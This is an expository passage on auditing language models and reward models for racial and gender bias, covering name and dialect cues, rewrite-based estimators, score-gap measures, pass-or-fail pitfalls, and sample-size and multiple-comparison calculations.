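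Class and foreignness are the most obvious of these extra signals. Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, asked 4,026 people in the United States about 600 full names. Respondents guessed that people with Black or Hispanic names had less education and lower incomes than people with white names. They were also about 20 percentage points less likely to think that someone with a Hispanic name was a US citizen. They thought people with Asian surnames were more likely to be citizens if their first names were English rather than Asian. Johfre (2020) tested 228 American names and found that most of them also strongly suggest an age, and that people are much more likely to perceive older-sounding names as white than as Black.

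An auditor can use such ratings to choose Black and white names that suggest similar incomes, ages and levels of education. Whether this improves the audit depends on its purpose. Matched names come closer to isolating race, but Crabtree and colleagues point out that class and race may combine to drive discrimination in real life. If most people with distinctively Black names are treated worse partly because of assumptions about their class, an audit with matched names will understate the discrimination they face. Running the audit with both typical and matched names would show how much the choice of names changes the results.

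A model may also react to a name because it is rare rather than because of the group it suggests. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) controlled for this with Chilean surnames, which can signal social class. It compared ten surnames associated with the elite, ten common ones, and ten rare ones with no particular class association. Eight language models guessed the status of people with these names, and all eight rated the elite names higher than the rare ones, so rarity alone could not explain the association.

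The surnames had little effect on how the same models rated otherwise identical applicants. For five of the eight, the difference in ratings between elite and common names was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. A model can recognize what a name suggests without rating the applicant differently, so the audit is still needed after checking that models recognize the cue.

Auditors need several names for each group. Young and Matthews (2026) note in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* that with one name per group, auditors can't tell a reaction to the group from a reaction to that particular name. Their audit used two names per group, which is enough to reveal a difference in results between those names but not to estimate how much results usually vary from name to name.

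### Pronouns, statements, dialects and faces

Pronouns and titles such as "Ms." signal gender clearly and carry less information about class than names do, but English has no equivalent for race. An auditor can instead state the group, for example by adding a line that says the user is a Black man. This is the clearest cue, but it is artificial in many settings. Developers also train language models to respond carefully to protected attributes, so an explicit statement might produce a guarded answer where a name would not.

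Young and Matthews tested this possibility. They gave four language models six cases of patients in acute pain, and either stated each patient's race and sex or signaled them only with a name. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no differences between groups in pain ratings or opioid recommendations with either cue. The results therefore gave no sign of a bias that appears only when names signal race and sex. However, this part of the study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid recommendations.

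Other cues change more of the text. A dialect changes the grammar and vocabulary, and an earlier conversation with the user adds new topics and makes the prompt longer. For models that score images, a face is the natural cue, but Crabtree and colleagues warn that images may carry even more signals than names do. Photographs of two people can differ in age, expression, clothing and lighting, and any of these might affect the score.

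Tonneau and colleagues compared four cues directly by sending three language models 14.8 million prompts asking for advice about health, salaries or legal problems. Some prompts included the user's first name, an explicit statement of race and gender, or an earlier conversation with someone from the group. In others, the request itself was in African American Vernacular English, a dialect associated with Black Americans but not spoken by all of them or only by them.

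The researchers also asked the models to guess the user's race, with "Unknown" as an option. The table gives the share of prompts with a Black cue for which each model guessed that the user was Black:

| Cue | GPT-5.2 | LLaMA-3.1 8B | OLMo2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.3% | 99.4% | 65.1% |
| Dialect | 9.7% | 14.5% | 0% |
| First name (range over three lists) | 8.6–35.6% | 4.7–11.2% | about 0% |
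| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% | under 2% |

A weak cue can make a biased model look fair. In the formula of Isley and colleagues, label bias adds to the score gap in proportion to how much the cue changes the predicted probability of group membership. If the labels favor white people by 0.2 points and a name changes the predicted probability that someone is white by 10 percentage points, the bias adds only 0.02 points to the gap.

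A model's stated guess about a user doesn't capture everything that affects its answers. OLMo2 never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models. Dialect also lowers a prompt's measured reading level, and a model can react to features like this without inferring the user's race.

### How far the cues agree

To test whether the cues are interchangeable, Tonneau and colleagues measured how much each cue changed the answer to each prompt, compared with the same prompt without a cue. They then correlated these changes across prompts. A correlation of 1 would mean that two cues raised and lowered the same answers in the same proportions.

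Three lists of names with little overlap gave almost identical results, with an average correlation of 0.99. Names and explicit statements correlated at 0.84. Earlier conversations correlated at about 0.7 with the other cues, and dialect at only 0.49. The Black and white versions of the same cue correlated at 0.98, so the choice of cue affected the answers more than the choice of group did. Part of the cue's effect may come from format, because adding any line about the user can change an answer. Comparing two groups under the same cue removes that format effect.

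Which group the models favored also depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, at least two cues showed racial gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The count for gender was also eight. The direction found with a single cue differed from that of the majority of cues in 32 percent of cases for race and 23 percent for gender.

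These figures don't show that the majority was right, and with up to a million prompts for each list of names, even a very small gap can count as a reversal. The dialect comparison is also lopsided, because its white version is standard English, which many Black people write too. Still, testing only names shows only how the model responds to names. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues that people really use and reporting a separate result for each, along with the range. An average could hide gaps, since 0.2 in favor of white users under one cue and 0.2 against them under another would average to zero.

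### Several cues in one application

Auditors can signal group membership more strongly by making several details of a text point to the same group. This takes a lot of work, as Gaebler and colleagues' hiring audit of teacher applications shows. Each application contained a résumé and a transcript of a video interview. The researchers first removed the applicant's name, titles, third-person pronouns and college. They also replaced details that might contradict the new identity, such as references to a husband, being a mother, or the applicant's ethnic background.

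They then added a title and pronouns for the new gender, and a first and last name drawn from 20 pairs for each combination of race and gender. They chose these names by training a statistical model on 100,000 entries from North Carolina's voter file and keeping the names that most strongly predicted each group. They picked the new college at random from three large, diverse and similarly ranked Texas universities, regardless of the applicant's group. A historically Black college would have signaled race, but it might also have changed the applicant's apparent qualifications.

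To check that the cues worked, they asked the language models to identify each applicant's race and gender. In most cases, the answers matched the intended groups more than 90 percent of the time, and most failures came from weaker models that gave no usable answer. These rates are far higher than the recognition rates for names in the study by Tonneau and colleagues, though that study used first names alone and offered "Unknown" as an answer.

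Gaebler and colleagues repeated the audit on one model, GPT-3.5, to see whether the models' moderate preference for women and nonwhite candidates depended on the setup. They tried rewording the instructions, providing only the résumés, and adding a reminder of federal antidiscrimination guidance. They also replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia, in case the model was matching teachers to students by race. The preference persisted each time. The published version of the study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), suggests that developers' efforts to correct bias after initial training may have caused the preference, but it did not test this.

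Even such thorough editing leaves traces of the original applicant. A simple statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from the redacted files alone, perhaps using past jobs or ways of speaking. These traces are the same in every version of an application, so they don't directly favor one version. But they may weaken the cue when they contradict it, as when a man's name appears above a work history typical of women.

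### Editing without side effects

Replacing a name in a fixed position changes one detail, and anyone can check that the rest of the text is the same. Pronouns are harder to swap because "her" should become "him" in "I gave her the report" but "his" in "her manager." Demir and colleagues wrote a program that chooses between them by looking at the neighboring words. It also doesn't change quotations, computer code or phrases such as "Black Friday" and "white wine." Running the program twice restores the original text, which is a useful test for any word swap.

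The program doesn't change names, and it changes every gendered word on its list, even when the word refers to someone else. "His advice to his son" becomes "her advice to her daughter," so the two versions differ in the gender of two people instead of one.

Swapping words from a list cannot turn standard English into a dialect. For edits like this, auditors can use a language model to rewrite the text, but the model may also fix typos, tidy the formatting or change the length. If the reward model scores tidier text higher, the measured gap will include the effect of tidiness.

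Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, remove this error by rewriting twice. The method, whose full name is Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, changes the attribute, changes it back, and compares the two rewrites with each other. Write R(y) for the score of a response *y*, holding the prompt fixed. For a response that starts in standard English, let *y*₁ be its rewrite in dialect and *y*₂ the rewrite of *y*₁ back into standard English. Then

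single-rewrite estimate = R(*y*₁) − R(*y*),

RATE estimate = R(*y*₁) − R(*y*₂).

For a response that starts in dialect, *y*₁ is in standard English and *y*₂ is in dialect, so the RATE estimate is R(*y*₂) − R(*y*₁). Averaging over all the responses gives the estimated effect of dialect on the score.

Suppose a response in standard English scores 3.0, the reward model subtracts 0.2 for dialect, and every rewrite tidies the text in a way that adds 0.5. The tidying happens only once, because a tidy text stays tidy. The scores are then:

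| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original, in standard English | 3.0 |
| Rewritten in dialect | 3.0 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 3.3 |
| Rewritten back into standard English | 3.0 + 0.5 = 3.5 |

The single-rewrite estimate is 3.3 − 3.0 = 0.3, which suggests that the reward model favors the dialect. The RATE estimate is 3.3 − 3.5 = −0.2, which is correct.

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is right on average if two assumptions hold. The side effects of a rewrite must not depend on its direction, and they must add the same amount to the score in either version. The researchers assume these conditions rather than show that rewrites meet them. In their experience, GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos in both directions, which fits the first assumption.

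RATE was designed for attributes such as sentiment and helpfulness, and dialect may be a harder case. A language model asked for standard English may treat tidying as part of the task and do more of it than when asked for dialect. If tidying adds 0.7 to the score in rewrites into standard English and 0.5 in rewrites into dialect, the final version scores 3.7, and RATE reports a gap of −0.4 instead of −0.2. The second assumption fails if the reward model rewards tidiness less in dialect. The true gap then differs between tidy and untidy texts, and RATE measures it only for the tidy ones.

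Auditors can check for side effects by comparing the original with the version rewritten twice. Both are in standard English, so any difference comes from the rewriting. In the example, the difference is 3.5 − 3.0 = 0.5. Reber and colleagues found a clear shift of this kind when they rewrote responses to change their sentiment. Such a shift means that a single rewrite would mislead, but someone has to read the rewrites to tell whether the errors cancel. Tonneau and colleagues had a native speaker of African American Vernacular English review theirs, which also guards against caricaturing the dialect.

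Translating standard English into dialect can affect a reward model's scores differently than translating dialect into standard English, because the two sets of starting texts may cover different subjects in different styles. An auditor who wants to know how the model treats people who write in a dialect should start from texts those people wrote.

### Whether an edit can isolate race or gender

Even a perfect edit would face a philosophical objection. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) sets out the usual causal account, in which race caused someone's worse treatment if they would have been treated better had only their race been different. Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that changing only a person's race is impossible, even in principle. In her view, racial categories are products of slavery, segregation,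 immigration law and other social practices, rather than biological facts. A name or a skin color signals race because of the meanings this history gave it, and those meanings affect how people interpret everything else about a person.

In her example, a researcher lists the same high school diploma on a Black applicant's résumé and a white applicant's. But segregation and neglect have left many Black neighborhoods with worse schools, so an employer may assume that the Black applicant learned less. The researcher could name a well-known, mostly white school on both résumés, but then the employer may make other assumptions about how the Black applicant got there. An integrated school would be unusual in many cities, and test scores reflect the same unequal schooling. For each choice, the researcher must know how race works in that society and judge what counts as equal.

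Kohler-Hausmann thinks audits can provide strong evidence of discrimination. In her view, this is because most people agree that applicants with these credentials deserve the same treatment, not because the researcher has isolated race. Audits provide weaker evidence when people disagree about that. For example, if a man and a woman apply for jobs with identical résumés and identical skirts, and the man gets fewer offers, whether this is sex discrimination depends on what one thinks employers may fairly expect people to wear. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) extends the objection to algorithms and concludes that common tests of their fairness might require an incoherent theory of what race is.

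One common reply is that an audit changes the decision maker's perception of the applicant's race, not the race itself. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* lists this among the main answers to the objection, along with treating race as a cluster of components that researchers can change separately. An experimenter can change the name an employer sees, so an experiment can at least manipulate this cause.

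Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, respond that perceiving race also changes what else a person perceives. They imagine an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches. She shows people a woman who waves a stick and moves her lips, sometimes with a pointed hat and warts and sometimes without, and records whether they scream. Those who saw the hat and warts saw a witch casting a spell, while the others saw a woman talking to herself and waving a branch, so the anthropologist would be wrong to think that everyone saw the same action. The paper cites psychological research that found a similar effect for race: people were more likely to see a push as violent if the person pushing was Black.

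Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that the anthropologist could study only how people react to hats and warts, but they call that a different study. That kind of study is still useful for a reward model. An auditor can establish, without any theory of race, that a model scores a letter 0.2 points lower when the signature is Lakisha instead of Emily. To call the gap discrimination, the auditor must also judge that the two letters deserve the same score, which is the judgment behind an invariant label. Extending the result from people named Lakisha to Black people in general requires evidence from other cues, and Tonneau and colleagues found that different cues often give different results.

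The objection also applies to the choice of names. An auditor who picks Black and white names that suggest equal incomes has decided that assumptions about income are not part of the bias being tested. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would ask the auditor to defend that decision, since distinctively Black names lead many people to make assumptions about income. A reward model that gives Black names lower scores only because it associates them with poverty could pass an audit that uses income-matched names and fail one that uses typical names.

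## Measuring the gap within a pair

An audit produces a score for each version of each pair, and the auditor has to reduce thousands of scores to a few numbers. Three measures are useful for this. They can give different results for how large a bias is, and even for which group it favors.

### Three measures

The mean score gap, the average difference in score between the two versions, measures how far the cue moves the score. Positive and negative differences cancel, so it helps to also report the average size of the differences, ignoring their signs.

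The other two measures come from Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, who put short statements such as "I am a woman" in front of otherwise identical responses. The win-rate deviation tells the auditor how consistently one version beats the other:

win-rate deviation = share of pairs in which version A scores higher − 0.5.

The deviation runs from −0.5 to 0.5. Ties should count as half a win. A model that ignores the cue gives both versions the same score every time, so counting ties as losses for version A would give this unbiased model a deviation of −0.5.

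The accuracy deviation tells the auditor whether the cue can overturn a difference in quality. It requires pairs of different responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one people preferred. Accuracy is the share of these comparisons in which the model gives the preferred response the higher score. Then

accuracy deviation = accuracy with cue A on the better response and cue B on the worse one − accuracy with no cues.

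The auditor should also measure accuracy with the cues reversed, because a cue that increases scores will raise accuracy when it is on the better response and lower accuracy when it is on the worse one.

Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 to any response signed with a white name and nothing to one signed with a Black name. The white version wins every matched pair, so the win-rate deviation is 0.5, the largest possible. Suppose also that, without names, the model ranks the better response higher in 750 of 1,000 comparisons with a worse one. Most of the score differences in these comparisons are much larger than 0.1. The better response leads by less than 0.1 in only 12 comparisons and trails by less than 0.1 in only 8.

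| Names on the responses | Correct rankings | Accuracy deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 750 | – |
| Black name on the better, white name on the worse | 738 | −1.2 points |
| White name on the better, Black name on the worse | 758 | +0.8 points |

The bias is perfectly consistent but almost never changes a ranking. The largest reward model that Kumar and colleagues tested showed a milder form of this pattern.

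The mean score gap and the win-rate deviation can also have opposite signs. If a white name raises the score by 0.1 in 60 of 100 pairs and lowers it by 1 in the other 40, the win-rate deviation is +0.1, in favor of white names, while the mean score gap is (6 − 40)/100 = −0.34, against them. Both numbers are correct, and an auditor who saw them would know to read the 40 pairs.

A small accuracy deviation is less reassuring than it looks, because its size depends on how far apart the test responses are. During training, a language model's answers to the same prompt may all be about equally good. Many more pairs would then lie within 0.1 of each other, and a small bias would often decide which answer training encourages. The measure also counts people's choices as correct, so a model can gain accuracy by copying any bias in them.

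### Cues in the response and cues in the prompt

All of these measures assume that the two scores are on the same scale. This holds when the cue is in the response, such as the signature on a letter, because the model scores both versions under the same prompt. When the cue is in the prompt, such as a line saying that the user is Black, the scores may not be comparable.

Because training uses only differences within a prompt, one can add any constant C(x) to every score under a prompt *x* without changing how well the model fits the data, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*:

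[r(x, y₁) + C(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + C(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

Suppose a reward model gives an answer a score of 2.0 when the prompt says the user is white and 1.7 when it says the user is Black. Another model could add 0.3 to the score of every response to the second prompt. It would predict every human choice as well as the first model does, but the gap would be zero. Adding 0.6 instead would reverse the gap. The training data give no reason to pick one of these models over the others.

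*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt doesn't change a language model's best policy under the usual training objective, although the constants can make training less stable. The paper's method, DPO, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. An auditor can still compute an implicit score for a response from how much training raised its probability. But the formula leaves out a term that depends on the prompt, so implicit scores under two prompts aren't comparable either.

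Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on ratings of single texts, for toxicity or factual accuracy, have no free constant. Training on comparisons between responses to different prompts should also put the scores on a common scale. Preference data typically contain only comparisons between responses to the same prompt, but *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical requirement for this restriction.

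Eisenstein and colleagues also needed comparable scores from several reward models to combine them, so they added a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each comparison toward a sum of zero. This sets the constant only by convention, pushing the average score under every prompt toward zero even if the responses to one group's prompts are all worse. A cross-prompt gap near zero in such a model would therefore not be evidence of equal treatment.

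### Scoring one answer under two prompts

Demir and colleagues tested Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model, on their invariant pairs, in which the user's race or gender should make no difference. A small language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt. The reward model then scored every response twice, once under the prompt it was written for and once under the other prompt in the pair. The researchers kept only responses without racial or gendered words that their word-swapping program would change, so the text was identical both times.

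| | Race (white minus Black prompt) | Gender (male minus female prompt) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | 0.243 | 0.236 |
| Mean size of the gap, ignoring its sign | 0.508 | 0.437 |
| Comparisons in which the white or male prompt gave the higher score | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Mean gap for responses written for the white or male prompt | 0.331 | 0.379 |
| Mean gap for responses written for the Black or female prompt | 0.153 | 0.088 |

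The mean gap of 0.243 looks like a bias against Black users, but it could come entirely from the arbitrary constants. The last two rows make it possible to separate the two. Let *c* be the constant advantage of the white prompt, and let *b* be a bonus that a response receives under the prompt it was written for. For responses written for the white prompt, the bonus adds to the gap. For those written for the Black prompt, it reduces the gap. Therefore

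c + b = 0.331 and c − b = 0.153,

which gives *c* = 0.242 and *b* = 0.089. The same calculation for gender gives a constant of 0.234 and a bonus of 0.146.

GRPO subtracts the average score for each prompt, which removes the constant but not the bonus, because the bonus differs between responses. Suppose response A, written for the white prompt, and response B, written for the Black prompt, have equal scores when averaged over the two prompts. Each response then leads by 0.089 under the prompt it was written for. Training would push the language model toward A for white users and toward B for Black users, even though their questions deserve the same answer.

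An auditor can measure this effect without estimating the constant, because the constants cancel in the difference of differences. The reward model's preference for A over B is 0.331 − 0.153 = 0.178 greater under the white prompt than under the Black one. The corresponding figure for gender is 0.291.

The bonus shows that the reward model encourages different answers for different groups, but identifying which group gets worse answers requires comparing the answers directly. The figures may also understate the effect, because the researchers excluded responses that mention race or gender, and those may be the most tailored to the group.

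The language model that wrote the responses had also had little chance to learn to tailor them, since its fine-tuning conversations did not mention people. Demir and colleagues scored both groups' responses under the same prompt, swapping any gendered or racial words to match. Before reinforcement learning, the two sets of scores were nearly the same. After ordinary GRPO training, the responses written for each prompt scored higher under it than the other group's responses did.

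### Why pass-or-fail outcomes can mislead

The yes-or-no outcomes of résumé experiments create a problem that Heckman and Siegelman identified in 1993. Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, explains their critique with a simple model of hiring. An employer calls an applicant if the quality shown on the résumé plus the applicant's hidden quality, meaning everything relevant that the résumé leaves out, exceeds a bar. Suppose that the bar is the same for two groups and that their hidden quality is equal on average but varies more in one group. If the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1 in one group and 1.2 in the other, and hidden quality follows a bell curve, the pass rates are:

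| Quality shown on the résumé | Group with standard deviation 1 | Group with standard deviation 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One unit below the bar | 15.9% | 20.2% |
| At the bar | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| One unit above the bar | 84.1% | 79.8% |

An applicant with a weak résumé passes only if their hidden quality is unusually high, and one with a strong résumé fails only if it is unusually low. Both extremes are more common in the group whose hidden quality varies more. A researcher who sent out weak résumés would therefore find discrimination against the less varied group, and one who sent out strong résumés would find it against the more varied group, even though the employer is biased against neither.

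The same effect can hide a real bias. Suppose the employer also subtracts 0.2 from every applicant's score in the more varied group. With résumés one unit below the bar, these applicants now need hidden quality of at least 1.2, one standard deviation above their average, so 15.9 percent pass. The other group passes at the same rate, so the audit finds no gap.

Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, concluded that audits can falsely detect discrimination and can also hide it. He reviewed in-person hiring audits in three American cities. In Washington, only the white tester got the job in 19.1 percent of audits and only the Black tester in 5.8 percent. The figures were 9.6 and 4.5 percent in Chicago, but 4.8 and 8.3 percent in Denver. Heckman argued that such a pattern might reflect how qualified the researchers had made their testers. This is possible, but Neumark points out that it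 isn't clear how the testers' qualifications compared with those of real applicants, or which group's hidden quality varies more.

The model also needs an extra assumption to apply to written applications. The employer never observes the hidden quality of an invented applicant, so all employers who see the same résumé should make the same decision, and pass rates should be 0 or 100 percent. Neumark suggests that rates could fall in between if firms differ in how much they value hidden quality, or if employers make a guess about each applicant that varies as widely as hidden quality does in the applicant's group.

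### Neumark's correction

Neumark showed that researchers can separate bias from group differences in the spread of hidden quality if they send out résumés of varying quality. The more hidden quality varies within a group, the less a better résumé changes an applicant's chance of passing. Researchers can therefore estimate the relative spread by comparing how much a better résumé helps each group.

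Take the employer who subtracts 0.2 from applicants in the more varied group. These applicants pass 15.9 percent of the time with the weak résumé and 74.8 percent with the strong one, compared with 15.9 and 84.1 percent for the other group. The correction has three steps:

1. Convert each pass rate into a distance from the bar, in standard deviations. The less varied group goes from −1 to +1, a rise of 2. The more varied group goes from −1 to +0.67, a rise of 1.67.
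2. Divide the rises to get the ratio of the spreads, 2/1.67 = 1.2.
3. Multiply the more varied group's distances by this ratio to put both groups on the same scale. The weak résumé is now at −1.2 for this group and −1 for the other, which reveals the penalty of 0.2.

In practice, a statistical model known as a heteroskedastic probit does all of this at once for many qualifications.

The calculation assumes that the employer values each qualification equally in both groups. If an employer gives a Black applicant less credit for the same degree, a better résumé will help Black applicants less, and this will look like a wider spread in the calculation. Neumark proposes a partial check. A difference in spread should weaken the effect of every qualification in the same proportion. If honors help Black applicants half as much as white applicants but experience helps both equally, a difference in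 spread alone doesn't explain the results.

Neumark applied the method to Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, in which better résumés had helped applicants with white names more than those with Black names. He estimated that hidden quality varied 15 to 37 percent more for applicants with Black names, though the data were consistent with no difference. After removing the effect of this difference in spread, he estimated that a Black name lowered the callback rate by 5.4 to 8.6 percentage points, compared with about 3 points before the correction. The experiment may therefore have understated discrimination, but the corrected estimates have standard errors of about 4 points, and only the largest is clearly different from zero.

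In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, Neumark and Rich (2019) found ten experiments with enough variation in applicants' qualifications to apply the correction. The results of all four housing studies held up. In the six hiring studies, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, became statistically insignificant or changed sign. Some of these changes probably reflect lost precision rather than an absence of discrimination, because the correction estimates the spread as well as the bias.

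Whether the effect of spread counts as discrimination is debatable. An employer who rejects an applicant because her group seems less predictable is still using her group to guess something about her, which is a form of statistical bias. Neumark gives two reasons for removing the effect. As far as he knows, the legal literature doesn't treat it as discrimination. The effect also depends on the résumé quality the researcher chose, so it is weak evidence of how the same employers treat the full range of real applicants.

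### From scores to decisions

Averages of continuous outcomes don't have this problem. If hidden quality averages zero in both groups, it doesn't affect the average outcome, no matter how much it varies. Neumark notes that studies of car price quotes are simpler to interpret for this reason. A reward model's mean score gap has the same advantage.

One exception is a model trained to predict pass-or-fail decisions. If it learned from the unbiased employer in the table of pass rates, it would correctly predict a callback rate of 20.2 percent for weak résumés from one group and 15.9 percent for equally weak résumés from the other. Its output is continuous, but the gap comes from the employer's bar for a callback, which shaped the training data.

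Converting scores into decisions also brings the problem back. Eisenstein and colleagues note that developers use reward models to select examples for further training as well as to score responses during it. Suppose a developer keeps only texts that score above a fixed bar. A set of texts averages 0 in both standard English and dialect, so the mean score gap is zero. The standard deviation is 1 in standard English and 1.2 in dialect, perhaps because the model scores dialect higher in casual writing and lower in formal writing. If the scores are normally distributed, a bar at 1 keeps 15.9 percent of the standard texts and 20.2 percent of the dialect ones. A bar at −1 keeps 84.1 and 79.8 percent, which reverses the gap.

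If the developer uses that threshold on texts like these, the difference in what passes is real, and the audit should report it. The difference is misleading if the auditor makes up the threshold, or tests only strong or only weak texts, and then presents the result as a general fact about the model.

The prompt constants also matter when a filter uses a fixed bar. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the bar is one unit above the average, adding a constant of 0.24 raises the share that passes from 15.9 to 22.4 percent. The constant that had no effect on GRPO would therefore let many more responses to white users through the filter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single Bradley–Terry score isn't a probability, and that developers who want to use it for safety filters need an extra calibration step. If that step ignores differences between prompts,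 it won't remove the constant.

The win-rate deviation counts only which version wins each pair, so it too depends on how much the gap varies from pair to pair. Suppose two reward models both favor white names by 0.1 on average, but the standard deviation of the gap is 0.1 in the first model and 1 in the second. The version with the white name wins about 84 percent of pairs in the first model and 54 percent in the second, for deviations of 0.34 and 0.04. Someone who compared the models by this measure alone would conclude that the first was far more biased, although its average gap is the same and only varies less.

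When a model makes decisions directly, the auditor can also collect scores for the same cases. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five language models judge matched cases using a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision and a ranking. The models said yes to 56 percent of job applicants and 56 percent of loan applicants, but judged only 36 percent of emergency patients to need escalation. These overall rates are worth reporting alongside any gap in decisions because they indicate how close the cases were to the threshold for a yes. A cue that moves every score slightly will change many decisions if most cases are near the threshold, but almost none if nearly all cases pass or nearly all fail.

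## Sample size, control pairs and checks on the audit

If an audit finds no gap, the model may be fair, or the audit may have been too small to detect its bias. Auditors can guard against the second possibility by calculating in advance how many pairs they need and by including control pairs for which they already know the right answer.

### How many pairs to test

The auditor first decides on the smallest gap that would matter. Suppose this is 0.05, which in a Bradley–Terry model means that people would choose the favored version about 51 times in 100. The auditor then scores a small pilot sample, computes the gap within each pair, and finds that these gaps have a standard deviation of 0.6. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works equally well for comparing two versions of the same text. If *s* is the standard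 deviation of the gaps within pairs and δ is the target gap, the required number of pairs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of size δ. In the example,

n = 7.84 × 0.36 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,130 pairs.

Halving the target gap quadruples the number of pairs needed. With 200 pairs, the audit would detect a true gap of 0.05 about one time in five, and would reliably detect only gaps of about 0.12 or larger.

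Matching greatly reduces the number of texts an audit needs. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 2 across texts, but the two versions of each text score almost the same, with a correlation of 0.955. The variance of the difference is then 4 + 4 − 2 × 0.955 × 4 = 0.36, which gives the standard deviation of 0.6. If an auditor compared unrelated texts instead, the last term would be zero, and the audit would need about 25,000 texts in each group.

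A language model that writes its answers can answer the same prompt differently each time, which adds noise. Averaging several answers to each prompt reduces it. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, averaging ten answers per question instead of using one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. He advises against removing the noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, because this changes the behavior under test.

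Yes-or-no outcomes need a different calculation, as Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson (2016) explain in *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies*. Only pairs in which the two decisions differ carry information about bias, so the auditor must also estimate how often the decisions will differ. To detect a gap of 3 percentage points, an audit needs about 430 pairs if the decisions differ in 5 percent of them, but about 1,740 if they differ in 20 percent.

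### Reused names and profiles

The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. Auditors usually break this assumption by putting many names on the same few profiles, such as résumés or patient histories. If a profile produces an unusually large gap with one pair of names, it will probably do so with others. With *m* pairs per profile and a correlation of ρ between their gaps, the required number of pairs grows by a factor of

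1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With 10 pairs per profile and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the auditor needs about 3,160 pairs from 316 profiles instead of 1,130 pairs from 113.

When an audit reuses the same few pairs of names, adding profiles can improve its precision only up to a point. Suppose the true gap varies from one pair of names to another with a standard deviation of 0.1. With two pairs, the average gap has a standard error of at least 0.1/√2 ≈ 0.07, however many profiles the auditor uses. The audit could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.2 or more. Detecting the target gap of 0.05 would take at least 32 pairs of names.

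*A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) analyzed a large hiring experiment with 76 first names and found that race and sex explained nearly all of the variation in how often employers contacted applicants with each name. If a model behaves like those employers, reusing names has little effect on the results. An auditor can't assume this, so Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, used between 670 and 1,452 full names per group, each on no more than 12 résumés. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a collection of test cases for AI agents, has only five names per group but checks how the results change when each name is left out.

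Treating pairs that share a profile as independent makes results look more precise than they are. When Miller recalculated standard errors for three common benchmarks to allow for related questions, they grew by a factor of 1.1 on one benchmark and 3 on another. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small. The simplest remedy is to average the gaps within each profile and analyze the averages. If the audit reuses both names and profiles, the auditor needs a statistical model that allows for variation in each.

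### Many comparisons

An audit of four groups in three settings with three kinds of question makes 36 comparisons. If the model is unbiased and the tests are independent, there is still an 84 percent chance that at least one will be significant at the 5 percent level. Two standard corrections work from the list of p-values, sorted from smallest to largest:

- **Holm's method** limits the chance of even one false finding to 5 percent. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/36, the next with 0.05/35, and so on, and stops at the first failure.
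- **The Benjamini–Hochberg method** limits the expected share of false findings to 5 percent. It looks for the last p-value on the list that is no greater than 0.05 × its rank/36, and accepts everything up to that point.

Suppose the three smallest of 36 p-values are 0.001, 0.003 and 0.004, and the rest are above 0.05. Under Holm's method, only the first is significant, because 0.003 is greater than 0.05/35 ≈ 0.0014. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, all three are significant, because 0.004 is less than 0.05 × 3/36 ≈ 0.0042.

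Either method must cover every comparison the auditor ran, including any left out of the report. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, does this by default. Correction also requires more data. To detect a gap of 0.05 at the strictest threshold, 0.05/36, the audit in the first example would need about 2,350 pairs instead of 1,130. Choosing one main comparison in advance avoids much of this increase.

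### Placebo pairs

A statistical test can show whether a gap is larger than chance would produce, but not whether group membership caused it. Models react to many edits that shouldn't matter. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9 percent of the time. When they instead reworded a sentence without changing its meaning, the model changed its answer 14.1 percent of the time. Without the second figure, an auditor might have concluded that the model was highly sensitive to gender.

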